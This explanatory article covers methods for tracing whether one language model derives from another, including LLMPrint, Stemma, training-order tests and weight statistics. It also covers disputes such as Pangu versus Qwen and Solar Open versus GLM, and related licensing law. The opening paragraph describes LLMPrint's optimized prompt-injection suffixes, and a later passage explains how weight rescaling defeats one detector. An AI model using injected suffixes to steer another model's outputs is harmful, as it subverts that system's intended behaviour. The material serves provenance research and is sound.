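*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLMPrint, a method that uses about 300 specially designed prompts instead of random ones. Each prompt asks for a random word and ends in a string that a search algorithm has tuned to make the base model slightly prefer one particular word over another. Such narrow preferences are unlikely to recur in an unrelated model. If the service returns only text, the investigator sends each prompt 100 times, counts which of the two words comes up more often and compares the results with the base model's. In tests on five base models and about 700 derived ones, this procedure identified 81–98% of the derived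 models, with false-positive rates of at most 1.5%.

*Stemma*, by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), tests whether a suspect model repeats the base model's mistakes. The name comes from manuscript studies, where scholars trace copies by the variants they inherit. The method picks 40 multiple-choice questions on which the base model consistently and confidently chooses a wrong option that an unrelated model rarely chooses. The investigator asks the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and counts how many of the 160 answers repeat the base model's mistake. On 770 pairs of models, the method identified 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

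On the same pairs and at the same false-positive rate, LLMPrint detected 7% and the test by Nikolić and colleagues detected 19%. Much of the gap comes from formatting. The base models were fingerprinted with plain text, while most of the suspects received their prompts in a chat format, as they would in a real service. When every model received plain text, Stemma detected 90% and the best competitor 82%. Stemma's developers ran this comparison themselves, but it still shows that detection rates from one set-up may not carry over to another. Stemma's 1% false-positive rate may not carry over either, because it comes from a threshold fitted to 672 unrelated pairs from five model families. The developers say that a score should not be the sole basis for an accusation.

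The best-controlled error rate comes from a test that only the base model's developer can normally run, because it needs a record of the order in which the model saw its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, rely on the fact that models remember recent training examples better than early ones. The developer obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each of many training examples, x_i, and calculates

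ρ(log P_suspect(x_i) − log P_reference(x_i), t_i)

Here t_i is the example's position in the training order, and ρ is the rank correlation, which measures whether two lists rise and fall together. Subtracting the score of an unrelated reference model corrects for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model cannot reflect the order, even if it trained on the same texts. The p-value is therefore valid whatever the data, much as in the weight test that shuffles hidden units. The team tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open models Pythia and OLMo, and the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million in all but six cases.

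The test works best when a service returns probabilities, though a developer can estimate them from repeated answers. A variant needs only text that the suspect model has already produced, such as social media posts. The developer retrains the last part of the base model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than it fits the retrained copies. A few hundred tokens can be enough.

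### Copied weights and copied answers

Two models can give similar answers without sharing any weights. Distillation, for example, trains one model to reproduce another's answers, which increases the agreement that most of these tests measure. Similar training data can have the same effect. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models sometimes behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

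Even their own test doesn't settle whether the weights were copied. A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends in some way on the base model's training run. The base model's answers also depend on that run, so a model trained on enough of them could in principle carry a trace of the training order. Stemma's benchmark labels distilled models by the weights they started from, not by the model that supplied the answers. That is the right label for a question about copied weights, but a model trained from other weights on the base model's answers would be a harder test.

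Planted fingerprints are better at distinguishing copied weights from distillation. A developer who distils a model collects its answers to ordinary prompts and is unlikely to send the secret ones, so the secret answers seldom enter the new model's training data. A model built from copied weights retains those answers.

A skill that almost nobody else could have taught a model can serve the same purpose, as happened in June 2024. Three developers, two of them Stanford students, had just released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which a team from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest had released shortly before. The MiniCPM team reported that Llama3-V ran on MiniCPM's code once its weights were renamed, and that it behaved like MiniCPM with random noise added. Shared code was weak evidence, as in the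 Yi dispute, and some similarity was inevitable because both teams said they had built on Meta's Llama 3.

The stronger evidence was that Llama3-V could read the ancient Chinese characters on Tsinghua's collection of bamboo slips. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to do this with unpublished images that it had scanned and labelled itself. Llama3-V also made many of the same mistakes as MiniCPM. To distil the skill, Llama3-V's developers would have had to collect pictures of the characters and ask MiniCPM to read them, which would be odd when building a general-purpose model. Two of the three developers apologised and withdrew Llama3-V within days. Its weights were public, but the bamboo-slip test would have worked just as well if the model had been available only through a service.

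## The Pangu and Qwen dispute, and enforcing a licence

A year after the Llama3-V affair, Huawei faced a similar accusation, this time based mainly on evidence from the weights. On 30 June 2025 it published Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, along with a smaller model and software for running such models on its Ascend chips. Huawei promotes Ascend as a substitute for the Nvidia chips that US export controls restrict, and it presented Pangu as developed and trained on Ascend.

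On 4 July a GitHub account called HonestAGI posted a paper that disputed this. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model with about 14 billion weights, and trained it further. The only affiliation given for its six named authors was the "Honest AGI Community". *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported that the person behind the post claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The post also cited a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

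Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had trained Pangu from scratch, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that it specifically denied having further trained another provider's model. The lab acknowledged reusing code, saying that some basic components drew on other open-source models and that it had marked their copyright in the source files (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That accounts for the Qwen notice, and as in the Yi dispute, shared code is weak evidence of copied weights.

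The HonestAGI page soon disappeared from GitHub, though the Wayback Machine kept a copy. A second anonymous post, "True Story of Pangu", then appeared. Its writer claimed to belong to the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab. According to Feedbagel's *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, the writer alleged that another Huawei team had renamed Qwen and DeepSeek models and presented them as its own. Both the writer's identity and the allegation remain unverified. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

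### HonestAGI's method

The method takes only a few lines of code. For each layer l, the investigator calculates the standard deviation of all the numbers in W_Q, which measures how widely they spread around their average. This gives one number per layer, σ_1 to σ_L. The investigator rescales the sequence to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, does the same for the other model, and correlates the two:

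z_l = (σ_l − mean of σ) / (standard deviation of σ)

ρ = (z_1 z'_1 + ... + z_L z'_L) / L

Here z' is the other model's sequence. A result of 1 means that the spread rises and falls in the same pattern across both models' layers. The method repeats this calculation for W_K, W_V and W_O. If one model has fewer layers, the method stretches its sequence by interpolation.

For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, Yoon and colleagues obtained 0.867 for W_Q, 0.928 for W_K, 0.939 for W_V and 0.973 for W_O, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. The team also plotted some known relatives, including Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B, and their curves stayed close together. Pangu's feed-forward matrices also resembled those of Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu has a different tokenizer, and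 the team guessed that Huawei had given random embeddings to the tokens that Qwen lacked.

### How strong the evidence is

Critics on Chinese forums objected that standard deviations are too crude to show that two models are related. The method does reduce a matrix with millions of entries to one number, and these numbers may follow a trend across layers that many models share. Suppose that in two unrelated models the standard deviation grows steadily with depth, with some random variation. The expected correlation between the two sequences is about equal to the share of each one's variance that the trend explains, so a trend that explains 90% of the variance produces a correlation of about 0.9. Similar starting values and training settings could create such a trend. Rescaling the sequences doesn't remove it, because correlation ignores the mean and scale. Correlating the changes from one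 layer to the next would remove a steady trend.

This seems to be a real problem, because some pairs within the Qwen family had values of up to 0.9, close to Pangu's 0.927, even though Alibaba presumably trained most of those models separately. The comparison group was also small, with twelve models, most of them from Alibaba or based on Llama. It did not include the smaller Pangu model that Huawei released on the same day, which could have shown whether Huawei's own training recipe produces the same pattern.

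The method had mixed results in later tests by other researchers. Its detection rate on AWM's benchmark averaged 75%, but Zeng and colleagues found that it caught 80% of the upcycled models and only 30% of those with heavy continued pretraining. Pangu would have undergone both. The method's scores for unrelated models also vary widely. Pairs that differ only by reinforcement learning, which hardly alters the weights, scored just 1.5 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair, compared with 355 for AWM.

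*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports errors on small 12-layer models. An unrelated model scored 0.95 against the base model, while a true descendant further trained on code scored 0.489. Yoon and colleagues had warned that their method might fail on models with fewer than a billion weights, so these errors may not apply to Pangu. In the same study, Code Llama 7B, which was made by training Llama 2 7B on 500 billion more tokens, scored 0.948. A score like Pangu's is therefore what one would expect from a heavily retrained copy, but models that aren't copies can also get such scores.

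A copier who knew about the method could also defeat it without changing any layer's output, by multiplying W_Q by a number c and dividing W_K by the same c. Choosing a different c for each layer turns the sequence into any pattern the copier likes. A low score is therefore almost no evidence of independence, though the possibility of rescaling doesn't explain a high one.

Pangu's weights are public, so others could run better tests. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used the products W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, in which that kind of rescaling cancels out. They calculated each product's singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues that other spectral methods use), normalised them to run from 0 to 1, and compared the two models' values layer by layer. Of the models they tried, Qwen2.5-14B and its fine-tuned version OpenMath-Nemotron-14B were the most similar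 to Pangu. Yi-1.5-9B and Llama 2 13B had negligible similarity to it.

This supports HonestAGI's claim with partly independent evidence, because the rescaling removes the overall spread that HonestAGI measured, but Wang and colleagues described the link as potential and called for further evidence. Their method gave the unrelated OPT-6.7B a score of 0.50 against Llama 2 7B, halfway up the scale, although the real derivatives they list scored at least 0.89. Like HonestAGI's method, it ignores the positions of individual weights, so a similar training recipe might raise the score.

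The two results together make it a serious possibility that Huawei started from Qwen's attention weights, but they don't prove it. AWM would be a better test because it compares the arrangement of the weights. Even the heavily retrained Qwen2.5-Coder scored about 38% against its base model on AWM, far above every unrelated pair. Yoon and colleagues give Pangu's training as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. Either figure is more than twice Qwen2.5-Coder's further training, so Pangu could score lower, but even 10% would be hard to explain without copying. Pangu isn't among the 150 pairs in AWM's benchmark, and nobody appears to have published an AWM comparison of Pangu and Qwen.

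### The Solar Open accusation

Six months later a similar dispute in South Korea ended in three days. The government was funding five teams to build national models from scratch and planned to eliminate one in January 2026. On 1 January Ko Seok-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one team's entry, Upstage's Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko pointed to the normalisation weights, short lists of numbers that rescale the values inside each layer. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he claimed 96.8% similarity in certain sections.

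Upstage invited about 70 people from industry and government to a briefing the next day and streamed it on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and copies of the model saved during training. Digital Today reported that Kim argued that normalisation weights are similar in all such models and make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open. Kim also said that Solar Open's tokenizer shares about 80,000 of its 196,000 tokens, or 41%, with GLM's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually share more than 70%. Upstage corrected the wording of its credit for some Apache-licensed code it had reused from Hugging Face.

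Kim went too far in claiming that the other 99.9996% of the model was completely different, since Ko hadn't compared it. But the objection to the similarity score was correct, as a short calculation shows. Take two unrelated lists of n numbers, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives about n, because the random variations cancel out. The squared length of each list is about n(1² + 0.1²), or 1.01n. Therefore

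cos ≈ n / 1.01n ≈ 0.99

The lists point in nearly the same direction only because all their entries are close to 1. Ordinary weight matrices don't have this problem, because their entries are scattered around zero. Subtracting each list's mean before comparing them reduces the expected similarity to 0.

Ko apologised on 3 January, explaining that he had gone public before finishing his checks. His company, Sionic AI, then redid the comparison in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* with two controls: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's unrelated Phi-3.5-MoE.

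| Pair | Cosine similarity | After subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Phi figures come from the best-matching layer, where Solar Open and GLM also reach 0.99. Each list has 4,096 entries, so chance would typically produce correlations of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Solar Open's layers were also almost as similar to non-corresponding GLM layers (0.94) as to the corresponding ones. An initial comparison with Phi would have exposed the error before anyone made an accusation.

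Sionic AI cautioned that normalisation weights alone can't settle the question and recommended HuRef and REEF, though REEF's high scores for unrelated models make it risky. Upstage's training records are better evidence that it trained Solar Open from scratch, provided the saved copies are genuine.

### What a match gives a licensor

Even conclusive proof that Huawei used Qwen would not show that it did anything forbidden. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, which allows such reuse, so Huawei would have breached the licence only if it left out the required notices. Falsely claiming to have trained a model from scratch is a separate wrong that mainly harms the customers, investors or officials who rely on the claim. In the Solar Open case, the alleged breach concerned the government programme's rules.

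A stricter licence gives a licensor more to enforce, but it isn't clear that copyright protects weights at all. US copyright covers original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court held that effort alone doesn't qualify and refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory. Opponents of protection argue that nobody writes the weights, because an optimisation program calculates them from the data. Supporters answer that developers make creative choices about data and design, or that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright covers. The European Union has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but it covers investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data, and weights look more like new data.

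Whether weights have copyright determines whom a licensor can sue. If they do, anyone who copies them without permission infringes it, even if they never agreed to the licence. A US appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a copyright owner can enforce the conditions of an open-source licence through a copyright claim. If weights don't have copyright, the licensor has to rely mainly on contract, which binds only those who accepted the terms. A developer who accepted Meta's terms before downloading Llama is probably bound, but one who found the same files on another site may not be. It is also hard to value the loss when someone fails to credit a free model.

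Complaining to the hosting platform is faster than suing. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a platform keeps its protection from liability by promptly removing material after a copyright owner's notice. The uploader can object, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Meta used this procedure in March 2023 against a GitHub project that helped people download leaked LLaMA weights. The platform doesn't have to judge a fingerprint to act on a notice, so a notice based on even a poor fingerprint could take a model offline for a couple of weeks. But the notice must identify a copyrighted work, and it is disputed whether weights can be copyrighted.

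No court appears to have ruled on any of the fingerprinting methods described here. The closest case is from China, where the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found in 2025 that a rival of the video app Douyin had competed unfairly by copying the structure and parameters of Douyin's model for turning people into comic-style characters. Unfair competition law lets a developer recover for copied weights without first proving copyright in them, at least against a competitor.

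### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Licence duties become less certain when a company keeps the derived model on its own servers. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed that its internal name contained "kimi-k2p5-rl", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor then confirmed the link. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Cursor's statement that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the base model. Composer 2 is therefore a derived model, though a heavily retrained one.

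Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, requires a copyright notice in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". Cursor's customers receive the model's answers rather than copies of it, so this requirement probably doesn't apply to what they receive. MindStudio calls it a grey area whether serving a model's output counts as distribution. According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the K2.5 licence also requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its interface. Cursor's reported revenue of over $2 billion a year is more than eight times the revenue threshold. Because the clause concerns the interface, it applies even if a company hosts the model privately.

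However, Cursor may have had separate permission. deepakness' *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5* quotes a statement from Moonshot describing Cursor's access, through the hosting company Fireworks AI, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Moonshot employees had earlier posted about the model and then deleted their posts. Whether Cursor had to display the name depends on the partnership's terms, which may have replaced the public licence.

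Apache 2.0 has no such clause, and it requires notices only when someone distributes copies. If Huawei had built Pangu from Qwen and offered it only as an online service, the licence would probably not have required any notice.
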